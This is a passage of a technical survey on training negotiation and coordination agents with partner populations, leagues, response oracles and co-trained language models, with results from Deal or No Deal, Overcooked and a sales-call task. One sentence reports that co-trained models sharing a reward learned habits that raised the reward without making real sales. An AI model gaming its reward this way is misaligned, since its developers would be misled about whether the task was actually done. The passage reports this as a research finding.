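Memory can also help for reasons unrelated to the partner. In one experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues, the agent could see only its own square of the kitchen. An agent with memory delivered 9.43 soups per game, while one without memory delivered 1.08. Much of this difference probably arises because the agent has to remember the kitchen. A better comparison for judging the value of varied partners is an agent with memory that had trained with a single partner, which delivered 5.8.

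Finding information about the partner in an agent's memory is weaker evidence of inference than a change in the agent's behaviour. Mon-Williams and colleagues could read some information about partners' speeds even from the memory of the agent trained with only one partner. They could read less from an agent that had met many partners but couldn't assign them tasks. Training encourages an agent to track differences it can act on. If every partner in a bargaining population settled for 5 and differed only in wording, an agent would have little reason to tell them apart.

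**An informed agent.** The developer can also train an agent that receives the partner's type as an input and see how close the ordinary agent comes to it. For Deal or No Deal, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that knew the other side's private values as an upper limit. The following ratio, which is an illustration and not an established measure, turns the comparison into a single number:

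(score − averaging score) / (informed score − averaging score)

In the 4-5-6 example, the score is (4.9 − 4) / (5 − 4) = 0.9. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than averaging, and 1 means it does as well as if it had known the type from the start. No agent can reach 1 in this example, because the first round is always a guess. The highest possible score is 0.9 with ten rounds and 0.5 with two. If the agent sees only whether there was a deal, the highest possible score with ten rounds is 0.67. A developer should therefore also report the highest possible score where it can be calculated.

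The ratio is unreliable when the informed agent earns hardly more than the averaging one, because small errors in either score then change it a lot. A badly trained averaging agent also makes every other agent look better at inference. All three agents should play the same frozen partners. Weis and colleagues found that agents learning the prisoner's dilemma together ended up betraying each other when they could see who they were playing, but learned to cooperate when they had to infer it, so the informed agent was not an upper limit in that setting.

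TALENTS starts as an informed agent, because it receives its partner's type during training and has to guess it only in testing. With partners based on the same fictitious co-play population, it scored 710 in an open kitchen, compared with 427 for an agent trained directly on the population. But GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners and receives no type, scored 617, so much of the improvement may come from the generated partners. In a kitchen whose layout fixed each cook's role, TALENTS scored 34, compared with 56 for the agent trained directly on the population. The researchers attribute this to the weak partners TALENTS met in training, but there was also less to gain from inferring a partner's type when roles were fixed.

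### What the game has to allow

In a single round of the demand game, the agent learns nothing about its partner before making its demand, so it can't infer what kind of partner it faces. The simplest solution is to play repeated rounds, provided the agent keeps the same partner and remembers the earlier rounds. If the game assigns a new, anonymous partner each round, the agent can again only average over the possible partners.

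Counter-offers make inference possible within a single negotiation. Suppose the agent proposes to keep 6, then 5, then 4, until the partner accepts. With the three types from the example, it earns 6, 5 or 4, an average of 5, which is the same as an informed agent earns. If each refusal shrinks the surplus by 10%, the average falls to 4.58, still better than opening with 4. This assumes that partners accept as soon as they are offered their usual share. A partner that expects the agent to lower its demands has a reason to keep refusing, and can exploit the agent's flexibility.

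Private values make refusals harder to interpret. In Deal or No Deal, a partner who turns down three balls and a book may be insisting on more than half of the total value, or may not value balls. The agent has to consider both explanations. Li and colleagues' agent does this by sampling possible private values and then applying Bayes' rule to the partner's strategy.

Talk can reveal a partner's type before either side makes an offer, but only if different types say different things. A partner who would settle for 4 can still claim to need 6, and an agent that believes the claim will ask for too little. The agent does even worse if a partner says it wants 4 and then demands 6, because the agent also demands 6 and gets nothing. An agent trained only with honest partners has had no reason to learn to doubt such claims.

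In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study negotiations that combine all of these features. Two language models exchange proposals and free-text messages for up to ten turns, then negotiate again with the full record of earlier games. Liu and colleagues prove that no policy is best against every opponent in a single game. For example, some opponents might make a good deal only after one particular message, and the agent can't know in advance which one.

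Repeated games give the agent a chance to learn what kind of partner it faces, but models may not take that chance. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, haggle over a price in 20 games, using seven different prompts for each side. For most pairs of prompts, the first model earned about as much in the last five games as in the first five.

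## Leagues and response oracles

A developer who trains an agent against a fixed partner population has to guess in advance which partners the agent will need. The alternative is a league, a population that grows during training as new and past agents join. Most league methods come from games that one side wins and the other loses, so they need changes to suit bargaining.

### Policy-space response oracles

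Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general recipe for growing a population, which they named policy-space response oracles. (An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response.) It works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as one that acts at random.
2. Let every policy in one player's set play every policy in the other's, and record the average payoffs in a table.
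3. Use the table to choose a mix of policies for each player. The rule that makes this choice is the meta-strategy solver.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against partners drawn from the other player's mix.
5. Add the new policies to the sets, fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 3.

Step 4 has the same objective as training on a fixed population, except that the solver sets the partner proportions and changes them in each iteration.

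Several older methods are special cases that differ only in their solver. If the solver always picks the newest policy, each agent learns to respond only to the one before it. If it gives all policies equal weight, the method becomes fictitious play. If it picks a Nash equilibrium of the table, the method is double oracle. With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a two-player game, though it may have to add every strategy first.

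The demand game has many equilibria, so reaching one is not enough. Suppose the sum is 10, demands are whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the first policy in each seat always demands 4. The best response to that policy is to demand 6, so after one step each seat has two policies. The table gives seat 1's payoff first.

| | Seat 2 demands 4 | Seat 2 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
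| Seat 1 demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

The population can't grow beyond this, because the best response to any mix of 4s and 6s is to demand either 4 or 6. Demanding 5 succeeds only with partners who would also have accepted 6. A solver that picks an equilibrium with a definite split has to choose between 6–4 and 4–6, so two developers running the same loop could end up with the incompatible conventions of runs A and B. If the loop starts from a random policy instead, it finds only the even split, because demanding 5 is the best response both to the random policy and to any mix of that policy and 5.

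Lanctot and colleagues warn that outside zero-sum games, responses to an equilibrium overfit to it. They therefore give each policy a minimum probability in the mix. This keeps old partners in training, but it can't add a convention that the population has never contained. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) tries responses to several widely spaced mixes at each step. That should help when different mixes call for new responses. In the demand game, though, no mix of 4s and 6s calls for a new response, so a developer would have to start with several conventions or add a diversity objective.

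Lanctot and colleagues found a large improvement in cross-play in laser tag, a grid game in which an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. They compared agents that had learned together in pairs with agents from a faster, approximate version of the response-oracle loop, which trains a fixed number of generations in parallel. On a small map, the agents trained in pairs scored 30.44 points per pair in self-play and 20.03 in cross-play, a loss of 34.2%. The loop's agents scored 28.20 and 26.63, a loss of 5.5%. On a larger map, the loss was 71.7% for the agents trained in pairs and 15.0% for the loop's agents.

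These agents were therefore much less dependent on a familiar partner, though they did slightly worse in self-play. But laser tag differs from bargaining in that a player can score without the other's consent. In a variant where the agents only gathered apples, the ordinary agents did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, so the loop had little to improve.

Much of the later work looks for better solvers. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, start with equal weights and gradually shift weight towards the policies that earn more. They stop before reaching an exact equilibrium, once the total amount that the players could still gain by switching policies falls to a set threshold. In a simplified form of poker, this approached an equilibrium of the full game much faster than the best earlier solver. This seems to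 be because an exact equilibrium of a small, incomplete table is often easy to exploit in the full game, which makes it a poor training target.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the learner with a language model that writes each best response as a readable program. This could be useful for bargaining, since a developer could see in the code what each partner insists on, but the paper concentrates on zero-sum games. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) applies the loop to language models that represent different cultures and try to agree on controversial topics.

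### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, wanted to avoid a weakness of self-play in which an agent learns to beat its latest opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. They trained 12 agents at once for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The agents had three roles:

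- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learned to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games in self-play, 50% against all past players, and 15% mostly against players they had forgotten how to beat and past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to a policy that imitated human play.
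- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws, even if they would do badly against anyone else.

Main agents met difficult past players more often. If x is the agent's probability of beating an opponent, the program chose that opponent with a probability proportional to

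(1 − x)^p

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would meet them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. In a smaller experiment with one race and one map, adding the main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Removing human data had a larger effect, lowering the rating of main agents trained without exploiters from 1,540 to 149, so the league refined human strategies more than it invented new ones. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals and trained agents to model their opponents.

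### When both sides can gain

AlphaStar's agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose a bargaining agent received the same rewards, with a win defined as getting more than the partner. If the partner demands 6 out of 10, the agent can accept 4 and lose, or reject the deal so that both get nothing. The second outcome counts as a draw, so the agent would learn to reject the deal. Rewarding agents with their actual payoffs avoids this, but the league's other parts also assume that one side's loss is the other's gain.

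In StarCraft, an exploiter can hurt a main agent only by playing well, but in bargaining, an exploiter trained to lower the agent's payoff can refuse every offer. The agent then learns nothing, because no reply would have worked. Lauffer and colleagues show this sabotage in a small cooperative game, where the adversary always chooses an option that gives both players −1. Their best-response requirement limits the adversary to the other options, and the learner finds a mixture that earns at least 0.5 on average.

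In the demand game, that requirement still allows a demand of 9, so an exploiter that minimises the agent's payoff would teach it to accept 1. Training exploiters to maximise their own payoff is better, because they would refuse a deal only if refusing could win them a better one. Real partners might also exploit that weakness in the agent.

The rule for choosing opponents needs changing too. Vinyals and colleagues explain that focusing on the hardest opponents approximates maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average. Suppose a bargaining agent is dividing 10 units with one of four equally common partners, who demand 4, 5, 6 and 9. Demanding 4 earns 3 on average but nothing from the last partner. Demanding 1 gives the best worst-case result, because it earns 1 from every partner. A single unreasonable partner can therefore reduce the agent's average payoff by two-thirds. Weighting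 partners by regret would reduce this effect.

Researchers have adapted the growing-population approach to purely cooperative games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, observe that agents trained on a population can still fail to cooperate with some of its members. Their method identifies these members and trains the next agent to work with them. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a second term in the objective that keeps the agent playing well with skilled partners. In Overcooked, the method outperformed earlier methods with partners of different skill levels.

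Applying this method directly to bargaining would reward concessions. An agent that demands 5 reaches no deal with partners who demand 6, 7, 8 or 9, and the best response to an equal mix of these partners in a single round is to demand 2 or 3. The next agent trained this way would reach more deals but give most of the surplus to its partners.

### Search with hidden values

Li, Lanctot and colleagues ran the most thorough test of response oracles in bargaining in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025). They used Deal or No Deal with structured offers instead of free text, and trained without human data. A longer version, *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (first posted in 2023), includes the appendices.

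Their agent doesn't simply learn a reply to each situation. Before each move, it simulates how the negotiation might continue:

1. A neural network guesses the partner's private values from the agent's own values and the offers so far.
2. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each partner policy in the mix, given those values and offers, and the program draws one.
3. The program plays the negotiation forward against that policy. For the agent's own moves, it picks the action a with the highest value of average result + c × p(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1).
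4. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, another network estimates the final result, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

In step 3, p(a) is the probability that a third network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is the number of those simulations that tried it. The constant c sets how much the program explores moves it has rarely tried. After 300 simulations, the agent makes the move that the program tried most often.

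The main limitation is that the program draws every partner policy from the population, so running more simulations won't reveal a partner that bargains differently from all of those policies.

Li and colleagues tested the search by training responses to three fixed opponents. They compared it with DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action without searching. The agents with search earned high payoffs after a few games, while DQN needed far more. Against the strongest opponent, which had learned through self-play, DQN still hadn't caught up after 20,000 games. At first, the learned guesses about private values were about as useful as random ones, but with more data they became almost as useful as knowing the true values.

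### Solvers that maximise the Nash product

The search replaces step 4 of the loop. Li and colleagues also proposed new solvers for step 3, which choose the mix x with the largest Nash product:

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' expected payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without a deal. A high product requires both players to gain. The program maximises the sum of the logarithms, which has the same best solution and is easier to optimise in small steps.

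The proof that the program approaches the best mix assumes that every combination of policies beats having no deal by some minimum amount. A population with incompatible conventions breaks this assumption, because two players who both demand 6 get nothing. The program may still work well in such cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

With the sets of 4s and 6s from the demand game, the splits 6–4 and 4–6 each have a product of 24. A version of the solver that can coordinate the two players' choices would use each split half the time, which gives both players 5 on average and a product of 25. An equilibrium solver that commits to one split gets only 24. However, the learner in step 4 sees only its partner's side of the mix, so in a single round it would still average over its partner's demands and demand 4 every time.

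Li and colleagues compared solvers in Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips and use them to move towards a flag. In their version, two players each propose a trade to a third, who accepts one or neither. The proposers can't see each other's chips. The researchers left out the search to isolate the solver's effect, and measured how far the results were from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

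The coordinated Nash-product solver came closest, beating the next best by three points, and solvers based on the Nash product took five of the top six places. The test boards were new, but the players came from the same training run, so the result shows that these solvers help agents find efficient trades with familiar partners. It does not show how they would do with unfamiliar ones.

In a second game, Sheriff, a smuggler offers an official a bribe not to inspect the cargo. The results suggest a trade-off. The solvers that aimed for a high Nash product or a high total payoff achieved a larger total than most others, but two older solvers left players with the least to gain by changing their strategy.

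### The study with people

Li and colleagues then recruited 346 people to play Deal or No Deal for 10 cents a point. Of these, 217 played 483 games with each other, and the other 129 played 547 games with five agents, meeting each agent once. Four of the agents came from the response-oracle loop and used search. The fifth was a DQN agent trained in self-play without search.

The researchers chose the agents by having more than 100 candidates play each other. Two "competitive" agents earned the most for themselves, Coop produced the best joint results, and Fair had the smallest differences in payoff. Selecting on games between agents was sound, because choosing the best of 100 by their scores with people would have exaggerated the winner's score. The table shows each agent's average points, with its score against a copy of itself for comparison.

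| Partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of both | Agent with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | – | 6.93 | – |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 6.52 |
| Coop | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 6.67 |
| Self-play DQN | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 4.85 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 5.04 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 4.97 |

Fair and its human partners together earned 97% as much as human pairs did, compared with 93% for Coop, 89% for DQN, and 83% and 76% for the competitive agents. Human pairs may have missed better deals, so these percentages don't measure the share of the surplus recovered. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 6.34 to 7.01 for Fair and 6.72 to 7.14 for human pairs. Fair may be as good as a human partner, but the study is too small to rule out a noticeable gap.

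Despite its name, Fair earned less than its human partners, by 1.41 points on average, the largest gap for any of the five agents. It was good for the pair mainly because it was generous to the person. DQN, by contrast, earned the most for itself, while its partners earned over a point less than people playing each other.

People reached a deal in 99.8% of games with each other and 96.2% of games with agents. Both rates are far higher than those in the free-text games of Lewis and colleagues, probably because structured offers make agreement much easier.

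Li and colleagues also excluded from these rates any game that ran past the two-minute limit, which removed 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. If these count as failures, the deal rates fall to about 82% with agents and 94% between people. If the time-outs were also spread evenly over the five agents, Fair's average would fall to 5.67, against 6.49 for human pairs, or 87% of the human average instead of 97%. Counting every time-out against the agents may be too harsh, because the software made them wait about ten seconds before each reply. But excluding these games hides a real problem when a partner bargains too slowly to reach a deal.

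### How much the population contributed

The Nash product of the two players' average payoffs was 44.51 when Coop played a copy of itself and 41.35 when it played people. Li and colleagues suggest that Coop had overfitted to conventions it learned with other agents, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. People earned about as much against Coop as its copy did, so the drop was almost entirely in Coop's own payoff. The difference could also be chance, because the average payoff with the copy, 6.67, is inside the confidence interval for the average with people, 6.11 to 6.75.

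The other four agents had a higher product with people than with their own copies. DQN's rose from 23.48 to 38.12. A hard bargainer does badly with another hard bargainer and better with a person who is willing to concede, so an agent's score with its copy poorly predicts its score with people.

The comparison between agents can't show how much the growing population helped, because they also differ in other ways:

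| Agent | Solver | What the search maximises | How it plays after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Correlated equilibrium, spread widely | Nash product | Searches and updates its beliefs |
| Coop | Equal weights | Nash product | Searches and updates its beliefs |
| Competitive 1 | Correlated equilibrium, spread widely | Own payoff, with a penalty for inequality | Draws from its trained policies |
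| Competitive 2 | Coarse correlated equilibrium, spread widely | Own payoff | Draws from its trained policies |

In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends a policy to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. In the coarse version, players must decide whether to follow the recommendation before they see it. Many equilibria usually exist, and these solvers select the one that spreads probability most evenly over the policies.

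Fair averaged 6.69 with people and the first competitive agent averaged 5.30, but both used the same solver, so the choice of solver can't explain the gap. Both successful agents maximised the Nash product in their search and kept updating their beliefs about the partner, while the competitive agents did neither. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Fair and Coop differ only in their solver, so they give the cleanest comparison of training mixes. Fair averaged 0.25 points more than Coop, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The human study doesn't test the new Nash-product solvers from Colored Trails, because neither agent used them. Both agents used the Nash product only to judge the results of simulated negotiations.

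Comparing the other agents with DQN also cannot isolate the effect of the population, because DQN lacked both the population and the search. It still did better with people than the two competitive agents, which had both. A fairer test would give the self-play agent the same search and the same aim of maximising the Nash product. If it then did as well with people as Fair did, the growing population would have added little.

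## Training language-model negotiators with fixed, pooled or co-evolving partners

Language-model negotiators usually train with far fewer partners than the agents in the cooking games or AlphaStar's league. Two models have to write a whole conversation for every training game, so training with a large population takes a lot of compute. Developers have tried three arrangements that take less. The agent can train with one frozen model, with a model picked at random each game from a static pool of several frozen models, or with a partner that learns at the same time. In the third arrangement, the agent usually also plays against some of the partner's past checkpoints, as in a very small league.

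### One frozen partner

Researchers usually train a language-model negotiator against a single frozen partner. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*: rewards stay stable when the partner doesn't change, two agents that learn together can drift into degenerate play, and a strong model such as GPT-4.1 gives the agent more to learn from than a weak one.

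The risk is that the agent learns the habits of this one partner. Wang and colleagues call the resulting loss the static-counterpart mismatch:

mismatch = J_train − J_held-out

J_train is the agent's average reward with its training partner, and J_held-out is its average reward with held-out partners. They prove that this equals a covariance:

mismatch = Cov(R, 1 − w)

R is the agent's reward in a negotiation with the training partner. The weight w is the probability that held-out partners would make the same moves as the training partner, divided by the probability that the training partner would make them. The mismatch is positive when the agent's highest rewards depend on moves that held-out partners rarely make.

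Suppose the training partner gives in at the last minute half the time, which earns the agent 8, and otherwise settles for a deal that earns it 5. The agent averages 6.5. If held-out partners give in only 10% of the time, w is 0.2 for negotiations where the partner gives in and 1.8 for the rest. The agent's average falls to 5.3, and both formulas give a mismatch of 1.2.

However, the mismatch also includes any difference in how hard the partners bargain. A tough held-out partner lowers every agent's reward, even an untrained agent's. Researchers therefore need to know how an untrained agent does with the same partners.

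*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains a buyer to haggle over prices with a frozen Qwen model, then tests it with GPT-5.4 as the seller. The reward is the fraction of the surplus that the buyer takes, or zero if there is no deal, with penalties for going over budget or breaking the format.

| Buyer | Deals with training seller | Deals with GPT-5.4 | Reward with training seller | Reward with GPT-5.4 |
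|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer | 92.0% | 75.0% | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| Same model before training | 73.4% | 60.5% | 0.013 | −0.274 |
| GPT-5.4 as buyer | 91.8% | 91.4% | 0.402 | 0.182 |

With the new seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by 0.36 and the untrained model's fell by 0.29. Much of the trained buyer's drop therefore probably came from facing a tougher seller, not from overfitting to the old one.

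With the unfamiliar seller, the trained buyer earned more than twice as much for itself as GPT-5.4 did, but it failed to reach a deal far more often. Any price acceptable to both sides recovers the whole surplus, so the deal rate is a rough guide to how much a pair recovers. By that measure, the trained buyer and this seller recovered less together than GPT-5.4 and the same seller did.

Bergemann and colleagues found almost no mismatch, but mainly because their agents had gained little from training that they could lose with a new partner. They trained two Qwen models, first to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. They tested the models with GPT-4.1 and with o3-mini, which was not used in training. When a deal was possible, the larger model's deal rate as a seller with GPT-4.1 went from 97.3% before training to 49.3% after imitation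 and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. With o3-mini, the rate went from 94.5% to 41.0% and then 95.5%.

Imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms, but reinforcement learning undid this. The reward for the outcome was zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss, so an agent gained nothing by refusing a losing deal. On most measures, the finished models scored within two percentage points of where they started. Bergemann and colleagues suggest training against several models or against the agent's own past checkpoints, but didn't try either.

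### A seller with several buyers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, tested an agent on what they describe as a diverse pool of buyers. Their seller negotiates privately with three buyers at once but can send only seven messages in total, so it has to find out which buyer can pay the most. In training, all three buyers were copies of one frozen model that had learned to haggle one-on-one. The buyers had different budgets, which the seller couldn't see.

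For the harder test, the researchers drew each buyer at random from three checkpoints of that model's training run, one of which was the training buyer. They also changed the distribution of budgets, stopped controlling the buyers' opening offers, and raised the number of buyers to five and the number of messages to nine. The seller's reward fell slightly, from 0.580 to 0.540, while its deal rate fell from 82.8% to 70.7%.

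Liu and colleagues conclude that the seller's strategy generalises well. But the new test was easier in at least one respect, because the highest opening offer came from the richest buyer 63.7% of the time. All 12 comparison models scored higher than in the original test, with GPT-5.1, for example, improving from 0.123 to 0.400. Only the trained seller's reward fell, and its lead over GPT-5.1 shrank by more than two-thirds.

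It also closed slightly fewer deals than the same model did before training (70.7% vs. 73.7%), but it still earned the most because it took a larger share in the deals it reached. Because so many things changed at once, the test can't show how much of this came from the new buyers. The buyers were also snapshots from one training run, so they probably bargained in similar ways.

### A static pool

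Training against a pool of different models should make it harder for an agent to rely on one partner's habits. Wang and colleagues tested this, but only in a sales task where the agent phones a potential car buyer and asks to add them as a contact on the messaging app WeChat. The researchers trained agents with 9 billion parameters, then had each agent make three separate calls to each of 500 test customers played by GPT-5.5.

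Their main measure is the fraction of customers who agreed in at least one of the three calls. They also report the fractions who agreed in at least two calls and in all three. The last column shows the average of these three fractions, which equals the success rate per call.

| Customer used in training | Agreed at least once | Success per call |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent only imitated real calls) | 62.8% | 29.9% |
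| Pool of three frozen models | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| One frozen Qwen model | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| One frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| A customer that learned too | 89.6% | 58.9% |

All the agents started from the model that imitated real calls, so training with the pool hardly helped. The pool consisted of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a larger Qwen model. The agent had about 4,000 conversations with each, and its average training reward was 0.41 with DeepSeek, against 0.34 and 0.33 with the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from the other two interfered with the strategy that worked on DeepSeek.

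This is possible, but the comparison can't establish it. Of the pool's three members, only DeepSeek also served as a single partner for an agent of this size. If GLM-5.2 or the larger Qwen model is a poor training partner by itself, an agent trained against the pool would do badly even without interference.

The result resembles that of Renting's experiment, in which adding competition agents to the pool made a negotiating agent perform worse. Renting's agent saw only a summary of past offers, whereas a language model can read the whole conversation, so missing information about the partner is a less likely explanation here.

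The pool may also have added little useful variety. Wang and colleagues wrote 3,000 customer profiles for training, with different budgets, concerns and personalities. If all the training customers followed these profiles, even an agent trained with a single frozen partner met a wide range of customers, and the pool mainly changed which model generated their dialogue.

The task is also quite different from bargaining, because the agent either gets a contact or doesn't, and the two sides have no surplus to divide. The failure of one small pool in this setting is weak evidence against training bargainers with pools, and Wang and colleagues didn't try a pool in Deal or No Deal.

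### Partners that learn too

A partner that keeps changing is harder to memorise. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a small Qwen model to play games, one in which the model played both sides and one in which it played against a fixed expert.

After training on tic-tac-toe, the model with the fixed opponent scored 88.0 in that game as the first player, compared with 75.3 for the model that had played itself. But in Connect Four, which neither model had practised, the model with the fixed opponent scored 20.4, compared with 30.7 for the other. The contrast was more extreme after training on a simple form of poker, where the model with the fixed opponent scored zero in all five other games.

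A score of zero in every other game suggests a general breakdown, not just dependence on one opponent's habits. Yuan and colleagues tested whether skills transfer to new games, not new partners, and none of their games involved bargaining. Their results support the idea that training against a fixed opponent can make learning too narrow, but they don't show that playing both sides helps an agent reach deals with unfamiliar partners.

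Training a model to play both sides can also stop it from learning. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one model this way on negotiation games that it could win, lose or draw. Its training rewards rose and its games got longer, but it won less and less often against a fixed Gemini model. The games had started to end the same way almost every time.

During training, the advantage, which is the difference between a game's reward and a running average of rewards, determines how much the model changes. If every game ends the same way, the reward equals the average, so the advantage is zero and the model stops learning.

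Their remedy, DEPT, keeps two running averages of the reward. The fast one moves halfway towards each new result, and the slow one moves only 5% of the way. The program then calculates how strongly to intervene:

λ = (1 − tanh|fast − slow|) × √(1 − H)

H measures how varied the outcomes are, from 0 when all games end the same way to 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common. If the two averages agree and 90% of games are draws, with the rest split evenly between wins and losses, H is 0.36 and λ is 0.8. As λ rises, training applies a stricter standard to the most common outcome and a more lenient one to rarer outcomes, which pushes the model to try something else.

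The smaller of two models trained this way won an average of 32.4% of its games against three outside models in a resource-trading game, compared with 20.7% for the best earlier method. It won 34.1% in a game of splitting a fixed sum, compared with 27.9%.

These win rates don't measure recovered surplus. An agent wins by getting more than its partner, so, as in the earlier example with AlphaStar's rewards, it scores better with no deal than with the smaller share. DEPT could also backfire in ordinary bargaining. If every negotiation ended in a good, even split, H would be zero, and DEPT would treat these deals as an impasse and push the agent away from them.

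### Separate models with separate rewards

Wang and colleagues instead train two separate models together, a method they call Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning, or IB-RL. Neither model learns directly from the other's reward. Training repeats these steps:

1. The two models negotiate the same scenario several times.
2. Each model receives its own reward. In Deal or No Deal, this is the value of its items, or zero without a deal, with a penalty for invalid moves.
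3. The program calculates a separate advantage for each model in each negotiation.
4. Each model learns only from the words it wrote itself. The words of its partner affect it only through how the negotiation turned out.

For model i, the advantage in step 3 is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R_i) / standard deviation of R_i

where R_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover its own results in the same scenario. Suppose one model earns 0, 4, 6 and 6 in four attempts. Its mean is 4, so training makes the moves from the failed negotiation less likely and the moves from the two best ones more likely. Its partner's rewards don't enter the calculation.

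Each model also has a pool of its own past checkpoints, which sometimes take its place as the other model's partner. In each round of training, the program picks one of three arrangements:

| Probability | Agent 1 trains with | Agent 2 trains with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Current agent 2 | Current agent 1 |
| 0.2 | A past agent 2 | Current agent 1 |
| 0.1 | Current agent 2 | A past agent 1 |

The checkpoints don't learn. Agents therefore meet past partners much less often than AlphaStar's main agents did, and all these partners come from the same training run.

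The program can also update the two models at different speeds. In the sales task, it updated the customer model half as often as the sales agent, in steps a tenth of the size. The sales agent's partner therefore kept changing, but more slowly than the agent itself.

Wang and colleagues tested the individual parts of the method only in the sales task. Giving both models a shared reward cut the fraction of customers who agreed at least once from 89.6% to 38.0%, because the models learned habits that raised the reward without making real sales. When the rewards were separate but the advantages were calculated from a common average, the fraction was 78.8%. Separation mattered in this task, where the two rewards were very different. The sales agent's reward depended mostly on the outcome of the call, and the customer's depended mostly on how realistically it behaved.

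The evidence for the checkpoint pool is weaker. When the researchers removed both the pool and the different update speeds, the sales agent began to repeat stock phrases. Its reward declined after about 25 rounds, and they stopped the run at round 39 of a planned 90. Because they removed the two together, the experiment can't show whether the pool was necessary.

It is also unclear how much variety the checkpoints supplied. Wang and colleagues compared the customer's wording at different stages of training. Similarity was about 0.74 between early and late checkpoints and about 0.86 among late ones, so the wording changed at first and changed less after that. Wording is also a weak indicator of what a partner will accept.

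The sales agent's success with one fixed customer rose early in training and later fell. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was adapting to its changing partner instead of memorising a fixed one. It could equally mean that the agent was forgetting how to deal with a kind of customer it no longer met, a problem that a checkpoint pool is meant to prevent.

### Surplus recovered in Deal or No Deal

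The Deal or No Deal experiment is the better test of bargaining. Wang and colleagues trained a pair of Qwen models with IB-RL and compared them with models of the same size that had trained with one frozen partner. All of them played 1,000 new scenarios with GLM-5.2, which none of them had trained with, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which one of the comparison models had trained with. The table shows results for the larger, 9-billion-parameter models. Each cell gives the agreement rate, followed by the approximate surplus recovered in brackets.

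| Agent | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its training partner | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained, agent 0 | 94.8% (81%) | 98.4% (86%) | 97.4% (87%) | 71.9% (64%) |
| Co-trained, agent 1 | 92.9% (80%) | 92.7% (77%) | 97.4% (87%) | 70.6% (63%) |
| Trained with frozen DeepSeek | 88.4% (75%) | 86.4% (75%) | 86.4% (75%) | 46.2% (39%) |
| Trained with frozen Qwen | 79.4% (59%) | 59.6% (45%) | 89.7% (70%) | 56.3% (45%) |

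With GLM-5.2, the better co-trained agent recovered about 81% of the surplus, compared with about 75% for the best agent trained with a frozen partner. Almost all of the improvement came from reaching more deals, since the deals had similar joint values (0.854 and 0.848). Counting failed negotiations as zero, the co-trained agents earned 56% and 63% of what they would have got by taking every item, while the agent trained with DeepSeek earned 52%, so the co-trained agents didn't reach more deals by giving in.

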